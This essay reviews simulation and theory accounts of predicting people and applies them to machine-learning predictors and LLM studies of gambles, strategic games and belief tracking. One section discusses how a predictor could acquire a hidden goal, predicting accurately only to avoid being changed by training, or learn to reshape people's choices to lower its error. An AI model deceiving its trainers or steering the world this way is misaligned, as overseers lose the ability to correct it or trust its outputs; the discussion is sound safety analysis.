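Apperly (2008), in *Beyond Simulation–Theory and Theory–Theory*, thinks the debate itself is to blame for the lack of progress. He argues that behavioural research has no clear way to tell the two theories apart, and that brain-imaging studies haven't produced data that can either. He prefers models based on more specific cognitive and neural processes.

*An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind*, a review of imaging studies, examines an account that combines teleology with an ability to recognise different perspectives. The account links teleology to the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region towards the back of the brain's temporal lobe. If so, this region should be active when people interpret animated shapes, rational actions or false beliefs, but not when they judge personality traits. The review reports that the imaging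 results supported these predictions. The results help to separate teleological reasoning from other abilities, but they don't show whether people do that reasoning with a rule or with their own planner.

Apperly's advice would improve many of the experiments. For example, asking how children suppress what they know is more precise than asking whether they simulate. But he seems too pessimistic about behavioural methods. Given its assumptions, Perner and colleagues' comparison distinguishes two processes, and it doesn't require every prediction to come from the same process.

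### Which combination fits best

Csibra and Gergely's division best fits the evidence on unfamiliar actions. Three-month-olds expected efficient reaches before they could pick things up, and older infants accepted an arm that bent in an impossible way. Efficiency reasoning explains both findings without assuming that infants reused movements they couldn't make. Accounts that put simulation first can also explain these findings if "reuse" means using a general planner, but they would then have to include an explanation of how infants adjust that planner to a body unlike their own.

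None of these accounts predicted the full pattern of adults' mistakes. Csibra and Gergely's division probably fits best if a limited planner replaces the ideal one and the observer has separate beliefs about what people want. Someone who predicts this way could foresee a wasted key and still miss the effect of owning a mug, because ownership changes what people want rather than how far ahead they plan. A mistaken belief about motives would explain why people expected their spouses to claim too much credit. Egocentric errors could arise when the observer fills in the facts, whichever method he then uses to predict.

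When an ordinary person predicts another in familiar surroundings, this combination is only a redescription. If the observer's model of human planning has the same limits as his own planning, both give the same answer, and calling one of them simulation doesn't add a prediction. The two can give different answers when the observer changes but the person he is predicting doesn't, such as when the observer receives a mug of his own or learns to count the keys.

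## What training to predict human behaviour would favour

Here, a *predictor* is a machine-learning system trained to output the next action, choice or word in records of human behaviour, such as chess games, shopping histories or text from the internet. It could in principle use any of the methods that people might use. At each point in a record, the predictor gives a probability to everything the person might do next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the system so that the person's actual action would have had a higher probability. It repeats this a very large number of times.

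Training scores only the predicted probabilities, so it rewards any method that gets them right. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) similarly points out that a language model, which predicts text, can reach the same conclusions about people as a human observer without using the same computations. To guess which computations a predictor would learn, we have to ask which ones predict well, how much storage they need, and how long they take to run.

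### Three methods a predictor could learn

The predictor could store regularities in behaviour. If it stored only crude ones, it would expect the friend with the dry tap to turn the tap on. But if the records include many people whose water was off, it could store the more general pattern that such people use whatever water is nearby. With enough records, stored patterns could cover most of what people do.

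A trained predictor could work out what a person wants and predict that they will get it in the most efficient way, as the rationality principle implies. It could also model how people decide, including their habits, their attachment to things they own and their failure to plan very far ahead. A single predictor could use each of these methods for different predictions.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, discuss when training would produce a system that searches for good plans instead of following stored responses. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search, because a few rules are enough for perfect play. But a list of every turn in a long maze takes a lot of storage, while a general procedure for finding a way through mazes is fairly short. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it might produce the general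 procedure even if the system was trained on only one maze.

They also give a formula for how this depends on the variety of situations. Suppose training has 1,000 units of effort, and each unit halves the number of candidate responses. It can use them all to tune separate responses to different kinds of situation, or it can use 400 to build a planner that contributes 10 units in every situation, and the other 600 for tuning. With 20 kinds of situation, tuning alone provides 50 units for each, and building the planner provides 40 (a twentieth of the remaining 600, plus 10). With 100 kinds, tuning alone provides 10 and building the planner provides 16. With these invented numbers, building the planner provides more than tuning alone once there are more than 40 kinds of situation.

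Human situations overlap a great deal, but the formula assumes that each kind needs a completely different response. Stored patterns should therefore stay useful for longer than the formula suggests.

Planning also takes time, and Hubinger and colleagues expect that if training penalises slow computation, it will favour shortcuts worked out in advance. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that standard planning algorithms may search through branching possibilities for as long as necessary, which a network with a fixed number of steps can't in general reproduce. Such a network can write down intermediate results and continue from them, but these take up room it could have used for information about the person.

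In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think that a predictor that performs at human level across many tasks can't consist only of a loose collection of shortcuts, because predicting people should require some optimisation. This seems right for such a system, but we can't infer much from it about a predictor that only has to guess which of two brands a shopper will buy.

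### The cost of ignoring predictable mistakes

Training scores each prediction by its *loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 nats if it was 0.5, and 4.61 nats if it was 0.01.

Suppose the records consist of choices between two options, and people choose the less efficient one 20% of the time. In a quarter of the situations, the person would be giving up something she owns, which the predictor can recognise. People choose the less efficient option 65% of the time in these situations and 5% of the time in the rest. The table gives the average loss for three predictors.

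| What the predictor expects | Loss when she owns the item | Loss elsewhere | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The efficient choice, with probability 0.99 | 3.00 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| The efficient choice, with probability 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| A mistake with probability 0.65 when she owns the item, and 0.05 elsewhere | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

A predictor that assigns almost all probability to the efficient action does worse than one that guesses at random, because its loss is so large when people make mistakes. If a predictor ignores the situation, the best it can do is make the same 80/20 prediction every time. Using the situation lowers the loss by another 0.19 nats per choice, so training will push the predictor to use it.

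Adding random noise to efficient planning wouldn't achieve this, because the inverse planning formula never gives the less efficient of two options more than half the probability, whatever the value of β. The predictor therefore also has to represent something about ownership.

But the predictor doesn't have to feel or replay an owner's reluctance to sell. A statistical correction that raises the probability of a mistake to 0.65 whenever someone owns the item has the same loss, so training on these records doesn't favour either method.

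When one cause produces many different mistakes, a model of the process that produces them is more useful than a list of the mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry when adding will say that 47 and 38 make 75. A predictor could store that person's wrong answers to thousands of sums, or it could add the columns and drop the carry. The procedure takes much less storage and works for new sums. For the same reason, training might favour a model of limited planning over a long list of blunders.

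The frequency of the mistake also matters. If people owned the item in only one situation in a thousand, and everything else stayed the same, recognising those situations would save only about 0.001 nats per choice. A predictor with limited capacity might never learn to recognise them.

### Predicting a mistake without being prone to it

A predictor that gets people's mistakes right needn't be prone to them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes he will make. When she plays him, she makes those mistakes deliberately. (GPTs are a family of language models.)

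Yudkowsky also argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer could start with the primes and multiply them, but the predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. He concludes that because predicting text is harder than being human and very different from it, a system trained to do it would be unlikely to end up thinking as humans do.

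The example shows that training can reward abilities beyond human ones, but it's weaker evidence about what a system will learn. A predictor that can't factor large numbers will predict that page poorly and improve elsewhere. When a mistake has a simple cause, such as dropping a carry, copying the cause may take less computation than any other way of predicting the mistake. Limited computing power could therefore make some of the predictor's steps resemble human ones.

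One reader objected in a later review that the post supports a claim about the training task but ends with a claim about what GPTs are. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* raises a similar problem by pointing out that, at one level of description, people also predict what they will sense next, which doesn't settle what else they do. Similarly, we can know that a system learned by predicting and still not know how it predicts.

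### A predictor has no self to start from

Simulation theorists argue that simulation is economical because people can reuse a decision-making system they already have. This argument doesn't apply to a predictor at the start of training, when its parameters are usually random and it has no preferences and no planner to run offline. If it later contains something that works like human decision-making, that must have developed during training because it helped predict people.

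Such a predictor would be using a theory by Stich and Nichols's test, even if it worked through a person's decision step by step, because it makes no decisions of its own and so has no decision-making process to reuse. A weather model also uses a theory to work through a storm step by step.

The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, uses "simulator" in a different sense. In a passage quoted in a reply to Yudkowsky's post, janus applies the word to any model trained to predict the next step in a record, whether the record consists of words, images or game positions. Repeatedly sampling a next step from the model and adding it to the record produces a possible continuation. The people in that continuation may have goals, but janus compares the model to a law of physics, which governs people and rocks alike. This use of "simulator" doesn't imply that the model reuses a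 decision system of its own.

A trained predictor also has no reason to start from the like-me assumption. A person who knows nothing about a stranger can start by assuming the stranger is like him, but a predictor would start from the people in its training data and narrow them down using any information it has about the stranger.

Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single, unnamed author. A third of the authors believe one list of statements, a third believe another list, and the rest believe both, even where the lists contradict each other. Suppose the lists are equally long and don't overlap, and an article begins with five statements from the first list. Nobody who believes only the second list could have written this. Someone who believes both and picks statements at random would begin this way one time in 32. There is therefore a 97%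 chance (32/33) that the author believes only the first list, and about a 98% chance that the next statement will come from that list. A predictor that ignored the author would put the latter at 50%.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, and it learned to distinguish the types of author although nothing in the data identified them. He argues that language models similarly infer rough versions of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these influence the text the models predict. This doesn't give the model as a whole a set of beliefs, since the next article it predicts may be by an author who believes the opposite.

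*Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that a highly capable predictor must represent the world around a person as well as infer the author, because what people do depends on their surroundings. The representation would probably be most detailed for whatever is close to the person. In the coffee case, that means the tap and the bottle as well as the friend.

A predictor without a self could still make mistakes that look egocentric if it fails to track who knows what. Suppose the record mentions that the water is off, but the friend doesn't know this. A predictor that doesn't keep the fact separate from what she knows will expect her to reach for the bottle. A person could make the same mistake by starting from his own beliefs.

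*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) recommends that a machine with no evidence about someone use its own thinking process to simulate them, partly because children seem to start this way. This works only if the machine has a thinking process of its own that is enough like a person's. A predictor trained on records of people could instead use what is typical of them.

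This could change if developers later train the predictor to act, by rewarding its outputs for what they achieve instead of for matching a record. It would then have its own decisions to draw on, but only after it had learned to predict people's. *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that a system able to reason about how people plan could probably use the same machinery to plan for itself. In that case, the predictor would make decisions with the system it had first used to predict people, which is the reverse of what simulation theorists say about humans.

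If the model kept using the same machinery to predict people and to make its own choices, its own preferences could begin to affect its predictions. For example, if further training made it indifferent to owning things and it then stopped expecting people to be attached to their mugs, it would be making a real egocentric error.

### Predicting the winner and predicting the move

A predictor can often tell what someone will achieve without knowing how. On the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players, someone rated 400 points above her opponent should average about 0.91 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. The predictor needs only her goal and the two ratings to predict that she will probably win.

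Predicting her next move is much harder. Suppose she has 30 legal moves, of which only three are sensible. A predictor that gives all 30 the same probability has a loss of 3.4 nats. If it divides the probability equally among the three sensible moves instead, the loss falls to 1.1 nats when she plays one of them. To do better, it has to predict which of the three she will prefer. If that depends on a trap several moves ahead, the predictor may need something as good as her own search to find it.

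The predictor can't work out a chess player's move from her wish to win alone, but it might not need to search in every position. Many openings are familiar enough to predict from stored games, and a network might recognise a good move from the pattern of the pieces. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a search through possible moves.

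The same is true in the kitchen, where knowing that someone wants coffee isn't enough to predict that they will choose the bottle. So if no record resembles the situation, a predictor that relies on goals needs a planner, as does one that models human decisions. In a model of human decisions, the planner also needs human limits, or the model will predict moves that are too good for a beginner at chess.

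Assuming that people act efficiently therefore saves a predictor less storage than it seems to. Once training has built a planner, adding limits to it could be a fairly small step, and the loss example shows why training would reward that step.

### From containing a planner to pursuing a goal

A predictor can contain a planner without having a goal of its own. A chess player who is playing White can work out a good move for Black and still want White to win. Similarly, the predictor's planner would use the goal of whoever the record is about, and its result would only affect a predicted probability. For the next record, it might use the opposite goal.

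A system that pursues a goal has to choose its outputs for the effects it expects them to have. Training on records of past behaviour doesn't reward this, because the people in them have already acted and no output can make them easier to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a pure predictor as *myopic*, meaning it makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never gives up accuracy now to make later predictions easier. Such a system wouldn't try to turn the world into a supercomputer to predict better, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

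That exception matters in practice. If someone asks a predictor what a determined burglar would do next and connects its answers to a program that carries them out, the burglar's plan has real effects, even though the predictor would have predicted the police just as readily. The 2023 paper agrees with janus that predictors can in principle be steered towards very different goals in this way, and it warns especially about a predictor that comes to predict a dangerous AI system instead of a person.

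A predictor might also acquire a goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A predictor with a planner already has most of the parts of such an optimizer. The paper suggests that predicting people might require a process similar to human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". But if those motives are part of the predictor's model of somebody else, something further would have to change before they directed the predictor's own outputs.

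Such a change might not show up in training. A system with a different goal could predict accurately as a means to that goal, for example because it expected training to alter it if it predicted badly, and its loss would then be as low as an honest predictor's. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that this is less likely for prediction than for most other training tasks. Both systems need a model of the world, and once a system has one, the aim of predicting the next observation takes very little to specify. A hidden goal would therefore have little advantage in simplicity. A simple hidden goal would have a bigger advantage over an aim such as satisfying human preferences, which takes much more to specify.

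The 2023 paper points out that a predictor also has to represent how events become data, such as which websites and years the records come from. A deceptive system might not need to store this, because it could work out what to predict whenever doing so served its goal. But it would need some way to tell how well it was achieving that goal. The argument depends on whether that takes more to specify than how events become data, which the paper leaves open.

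A capable predictor may also have to choose which calculations to do. If it is predicting what someone concluded after two weeks on a problem, it can't repeat all her reasoning, so it has to pick the steps worth working out. This is planning for the predictor's own task, so *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists managing these internal resources in the right way as a further requirement for a safe predictor. A preference for useful calculations is very different from a preference about the world, but it belongs to the predictor and not to the person it is predicting.

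The argument from finished records also fails if the predictor's outputs affect what it has to predict later. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* objects that *Simulators* assumes the simulator doesn't act on the world. It draws on active inference, a theory that an organism can reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it senses either by changing its expectations or by acting. janus, who wrote *Simulators*, agreed with most of the comparison in a comment on that post. Kulveit (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, gives reasons why language models may soon be trained on the effects of their own outputs, and warns that they could then develop a drive to reduce their errors by changing the world.

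Suppose a predictor recommends products and then trains on what people buy. It could reduce its loss by learning more about their tastes, or by recommending the same few products until everybody's purchases become easy to predict. If developers set up training so that each update only corrects the last prediction, the predictor may still narrow people's choices by accident. But if updates also reward recommendations that make later purchases easier to predict, training would favour a predictor that plans its recommendations to have that effect.

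## How existing models predict people

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five of the leading language models of 2024 which of two gambles a person would choose. When the models reasoned before answering, they predicted that people would pick the gamble with the higher average winnings far more consistently than people do. If training rewards only accurate predictions, a model should instead predict people's mistakes as readily as their good decisions, at least where its training data show both.

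### Gambles and sweets

A gamble's expected value is its average winnings, so a 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6. Many people would choose $5 for certain over this gamble, although someone who cared only about expected value would choose the gamble.

Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a large dataset of people's choices between gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem. The models either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). The table compares some of the models' predictions with the choice that has the higher expected value and with what people chose.

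| Who chose or predicted | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering at once | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Reasoning hardly improved GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people's choices, and it raised the average squared error of its predictions from 0.14 to 0.16. One reason is that a model that reasoned first gave the same answer every time, which amounts to predicting that everyone would make the same choice. If 60% of people take a gamble and a model predicts that all of them will, its squared error is 0.16. A prediction of 50% would have a squared error of 0.01.

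The quick answers weren't especially human-like either. The researchers fitted 18 models of decision-making to GPT-4 Turbo's quick answers. According to the best-fitting one, GPT-4 Turbo predicted rational choices in some cases and ignored the probabilities in others. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had actually chosen.

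These errors don't necessarily show that the models apply the rationality principle, because the models may have been wrong about what people want rather than about how well they pursue it. Someone who takes the certain $5 may simply dislike risk, in which case she is pursuing what she wants efficiently. The Yale seniors may have made the same kind of mistake about Milgram's participants.

In a second task, the models inferred preferences from choices. The task used material from a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, in which people saw 47 decisions and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a certain sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. The models compared all 1,081 pairs of decisions.

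When the items were sweets, GPT-4o's ranking after reasoning had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking and 0.95 with that of a rational model, which applies Bayes' rule to choices much as inverse planning does. With electric shocks, the correlation was 0.87 with people's ranking and at most 0.74 with a rational model's. So where people's inferences differed from the rational ones, GPT-4o's were closer to people's.

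GPT-4o therefore matched how people interpret each other's choices much better than it matched the choices themselves. This makes sense if the models learned people's assumption that others are rational. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, so we can't tell whether the models overestimated people's rationality more than people would. They mention a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, in which people predicted that others would be less swayed by risk than they were themselves.

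### Guessing what others will guess

In the guess-the-number game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as half. If the others average 50, the best guess is about 25. If they have all worked this out and guess 25, the best guess is about 12.5, and so on down to 0. Players therefore have to predict how far the others will reason.

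In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues gave this game to five models released in 2024 and 2025. They collected 50 answers from each model in each of 16 scenarios taken from experiments with people. Two of the scenarios came from a 1995 experiment by Rosemarie Nagel, in which students' guesses averaged 27.05 when the target was half the average and 36.73 when it was two-thirds. Every model guessed lower in both. The paper concludes that language models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

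The best guess against 17 opponents averaging 27.05 was about 13, so guessing well below the students' average doesn't mean that the models overrated them. If we assume that each player was trying to hit the target, we can use their guess to calculate the average they expected from the other 17.

| Player | Guess, target half | Average expected from others | Guess, target two-thirds | Average expected from others |
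|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 27.05 | 56 | 36.73 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 20.42 | 42 | 22.01 | 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.58 | 40 | 22.24 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 | 26 | 16.22 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.17 | 19 | 14.86 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 | 4 | 2.80 | 4 |

By this measure, Gemini and Llama overestimated the students in both games, Llama by a lot. Claude was almost exactly right in the first game and overestimated them in the second. The two GPT models underestimated them in the first game and were only slightly off in the second. The students seem to have expected too little of each other, though many of them may not have worked out a best guess.

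The models' guesses also varied with their opponents. When the target was half the average, Claude guessed 5.36 against people with high scores on a test of cognitive reflection and 21.00 against people with low scores. The prompt also described Claude as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so it could have guessed higher against the low scorers because it expected weaker play or because it was playing the part of a weaker player.

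With only two players and a target of two-thirds of the average, a player doesn't need to predict the opponent, because the lower number always wins and 0 can't lose. Against first-year students, the models' average guesses ranged from about 19 to 26. The models seem to have tried to predict their opponent even though they didn't need to. Most people also miss this, and in the original experiment only 10% of students and 37% of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

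*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) analyses the same game by the number of steps a player reasons. It reports that models that reason before answering do much better than other models and can outperform people. But the number of steps depends on both how far a player can reason and how far she expects others to reason. A player who could reason three steps ahead should stop at two if she expects everyone else to stop at one. To find out whether a model overrates its opponents, an experimenter should also ask it what they will guess.

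### Newer models

Tests on newer models mostly measure the models' own choices. These choices are evidence of how the models predict people only if the models use the same process for both. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning brings models' choices closer to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Without explicit instructions, models that reason default to maximising expected gains. Newer models therefore still have the tendency that could have produced the biased predictions in 2024.

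*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) had people and models play repeatedly against simple programs. GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 won more often than people, mainly because they spotted the programs' patterns sooner, but people eventually won about as often. A model that used its own play to predict a person's would probably overestimate how fast the person learns.

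*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader comparison, testing 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 experiments about topics such as moral judgement, physical reasoning and theory of mind. The models received the same instructions as the participants. On text, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93% for other people's answers. On video, the best model accounted for 43%.

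Larger models did better. Among models whose size is public, newer ones were not reliably better on text once the researchers allowed for size.

Wu and colleagues argue that reasoning too well is not why models match people poorly. In the eleven experiments that reported people's accuracy, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The model also matched people better in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs.

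This is good evidence that overestimating people's rationality isn't the general explanation for the poor fit. It's weak evidence about gambles, because the researchers chose experiments in which people perform close to the optimum. A model that overestimated people's rationality would seldom be wrong in such experiments.

### Models trained on people's choices

The models described so far learned about people mostly from text, which seldom records what thousands of people did when they faced the same choice. A model can also learn directly from such records. Joshua Peterson and colleagues showed in 2021 that fairly simple machine-learning models could capture the choices in choices13k. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz later trained a language model on the same data, and it performed similarly, according to Liu and colleagues. So language models can represent how people choose between gambles,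 but without this extra training they either haven't learned it or don't use it.

Centaur, which Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, applies this approach to many kinds of psychological experiments. Similarly, the Maia models predict the moves of human chess players at set levels of skill, including their mistakes.

We can't tell from either case which method the model uses. A Maia model could have stored the kinds of position in which weak players go wrong, or it could look ahead only as far as they do. The two methods would give different predictions in an unfamiliar position where the danger is two moves away and nothing on the board looks like a typical trap.

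Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that predicting people's choices accurately is not enough to show that a model explains them. He accepts that models trained on human choices can predict them impressively well and should get credit for that. But a model can predict a pattern of choices between gambles without identifying its cause, because the same pattern could result from disliking risk, weighing losses more heavily than gains, attending to the most striking outcome, or several of these at once.

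Asking the model to explain its prediction doesn't solve this. If it writes that people will refuse a gamble because they hate losing money, it could have predicted the refusal in some other way and then added a reason that sounds right. Wang suggests withholding or swapping the outcome to see whether the explanation still fits. If the model explains a refusal just as fluently when the person accepted, we learn little from its explanations about why people refuse.

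### Text, later training or the prompt?

Models may assume that people are rational because of the text they learn from, their later training, or the way researchers word the prompt. The prompt has the clearest effect. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the option with the higher expected value rose from 0.28 to 0.94 when it was prompted to reason first, with no change in its training.

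But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because a model reasoning about a gamble could write that most people prefer a sure thing and predict accordingly. Something in its training must have made it calculate the average winnings instead.

Liu and colleagues suspect that models may get too favourable a picture of how people think from their training text, because books and articles are edited to remove mistakes and fallacies. Developers often train models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Liu and colleagues also suggest that these judges may reward what they expect from a language model rather than what a person would say.

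Another kind of later training rewards correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. Wu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why models have improved so much faster in those subjects than at matching people. It might also explain the bias, because a model with a lot of practice at calculation could evaluate the gamble when asked what a gambler would do.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models questions that psychologists had used to demonstrate human biases. On six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. But on ten questions about beliefs, such as judgements of probability, more advanced models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, Gemini 1.5 Flash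 five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. If so, feedback should have reduced the bias about gambles, not caused it. But the two studies aren't directly comparable. Bini and colleagues asked the models for their own answers, and some of the questions come from famous papers by Kahneman and Tversky. The larger models may have memorized more of what has been written about those questions. Although the paper is from 2026, the models they tested are about as old as those in the gambling study.

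Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same model after each stage of its training, with and without reasoning. If a model trained only to predict text already predicts that people will maximise their winnings, later training isn't needed to produce the bias. If the bias appears only after training on problems with correct answers, learning to predict text doesn't explain it alone. Researchers could also show the model a few dozen real choices before asking for a prediction. A large improvement would suggest that the model had already learned how people choose, and that the prompt only needed to make clear that the question was about them.

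### The same answer by a different route

Hu and colleagues distinguish giving the same answers as people from computing them in the same way. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees a red dot on its forehead in a mirror and touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but children who pass might still recognise themselves.

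They think the same confusion explains why researchers disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind. Those who say yes mostly point to models that give the same answers as people, while those who say no mostly point to small changes in a story that confuse a model but wouldn't confuse a person. These failures suggest that the model reached its earlier answers in a different way than people do.

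*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether models that choose like people do so for the same reason. It started from an economic theory of how the setting affects what people buy. In a farm shop, a customer sees jam as a treat, so she focuses more on quality and less on price, and buys the expensive jar. In a convenience store, she sees it as a staple, and price matters more.

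Researchers gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, a choice between a standard and a premium version of many products. They added a sentence that made the purchase sound like either a treat or a routine errand. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase sounded like a treat, and the average model was more than twice as likely to do so.

They then varied price and quality separately to see how much each mattered to the model. The theory implies that a treat should make price matter less and quality matter more. They could measure this for ten of the models, using five pairs of sentences. Only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence pair showed both changes, and we would expect about 25% if each change were equally likely to go either way.

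So the setting shifted the models' choices in the human direction, but apparently not through the mechanism the theory proposes. The setting did matter most when it was unclear whether a product was a treat or a staple, as the theory predicts. No human participants answered these questions, so the comparison relies on the theory being right about people. If people don't reweigh price and quality as the theory claims, the models may be more like them than this comparison suggests.

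### Looking inside the models

Researchers can inspect the inner workings of a trained network in ways they can't with a human chess player. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported evidence of look-ahead in a neural network that plays chess, as Hubinger and colleagues had conjectured.

A network that predicts a beginner's chess moves should look no further ahead than the beginner does. If the Maia models for weaker players looked fewer moves ahead than the models for stronger players, this would be good evidence that they had learned a planner with human limits. If none of the models looked ahead, they would more likely be relying on stored patterns.

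To predict someone who is mistaken about the facts, a model also has to track what she believes. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Mohsen Jamali and colleagues, which found that the internal states of language models carried information about whether a character's belief was true or false. This doesn't show that the models use that information to answer. To show that, a researcher would have to change the internal state from "true" to "false" and check that the answer changes to match.

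Tracking beliefs isn't enough to predict actions either. In another 2023 study, by Pei Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track what characters believed but did poorly at inferring what they would do as a result. An observer with this weakness would know that his friend hasn't heard about the water supply but wouldn't expect her to turn on the tap.

Later models may have a similar difficulty. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote a program that generates stories about characters who move from room to room. They asked some questions about beliefs, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is, and others about events, such as where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. They set up the stories so that both questions had the same answer.

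GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 did far worse on the questions about beliefs, and GPT-5.4 was only nine points better at them than GPT-4, a model about three years older. Because the paired questions have the same answer, the trouble wasn't just that the models had lost track of the story. The Qwen 3.5 models did about equally well on both kinds of question. Across a wider set of tasks, models had the most trouble reasoning about characters' goals. These results describe the models' behaviour, but don't show what the models did instead.

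A model might predict other people with the same internal states that lead to its own choices. Liu and colleagues found a behavioural hint about this by also asking the models what they would choose themselves. After reasoning, GPT-4o's own choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the higher expected value, compared with 0.94 for its predictions about people. The model could be using one process for both, or two that both calculate average winnings. Its different predictions for monkeys suggest that it doesn't simply report its own choice for everyone, but an observer who predicts by simulation would also make adjustments.

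### Changing the model's own preferences

Earlier we imagined giving an observer a mug and seeing whether his predictions about other people's mugs changed. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model, with much more control, by changing the model's own preferences and checking whether its predictions of other people's preferences change to match.

The test needs a preference that clearly differs between models and people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a suitable one. People and models were shown ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the box that hid a coin. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, people bet about a quarter of what they had, and they bet much more when the split was nine to one. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever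 the split. A model that relied on its own betting to predict people would therefore predict much larger bets than people make.

The experiment could go as follows:

1. The researchers record how much the model bets at each split, and how much it predicts that various people will bet. They ask these questions in separate conversations, so that the model can't copy one answer from another.
2. They train the model to bet cautiously, using examples that mention only its own bets and never anyone else's.
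3. They ask all the questions again, along with some unrelated ones whose answers are also percentages.

The results would help to separate four explanations of what the training changed.

| What the training changed | The model's own bets | Its predictions about people | Its other percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference that it uses only for itself | Lower | Same | Same |
| A preference that it also uses to predict people | Lower | Lower | Same |
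| What it believes about how people bet | Lower | Lower | Same |
| A habit of giving low numbers | Lower | Lower | Lower |

If the predictions stayed the same, the model would probably have a separate way of predicting people, based on either stored patterns or a model of how they decide. If the predictions fell while the unrelated answers didn't, the model might be reusing its own decision-making, or it might have taken the examples of cautious betting as evidence that people bet cautiously.

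To tell these apart, the researchers could change the preference temporarily, without training. They would look for the internal states that make the model bet boldly, alter them while it places a bet, and confirm that it bets less. Then they would make the same alteration while it predicts what somebody else will bet. Without new examples, the model couldn't have learned anything more about people. If it still predicted lower bets, and its predictions went back up when the researchers undid the change, it was probably using the same mechanism to place its own bets and to predict other people's.

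They would still have to rule out having altered something more general, such as how the model represents probabilities. For instance, they could ask the model how likely the coin is to be under a red box, or ask it to predict the bets of a simple program that always bets half of what it has. Neither answer should change if the alteration affects only a preference.

The test wouldn't work on Maia, or any other model trained only to predict people, because such a model has no preference of its own to alter. It suits models that developers have trained further to make good decisions themselves.
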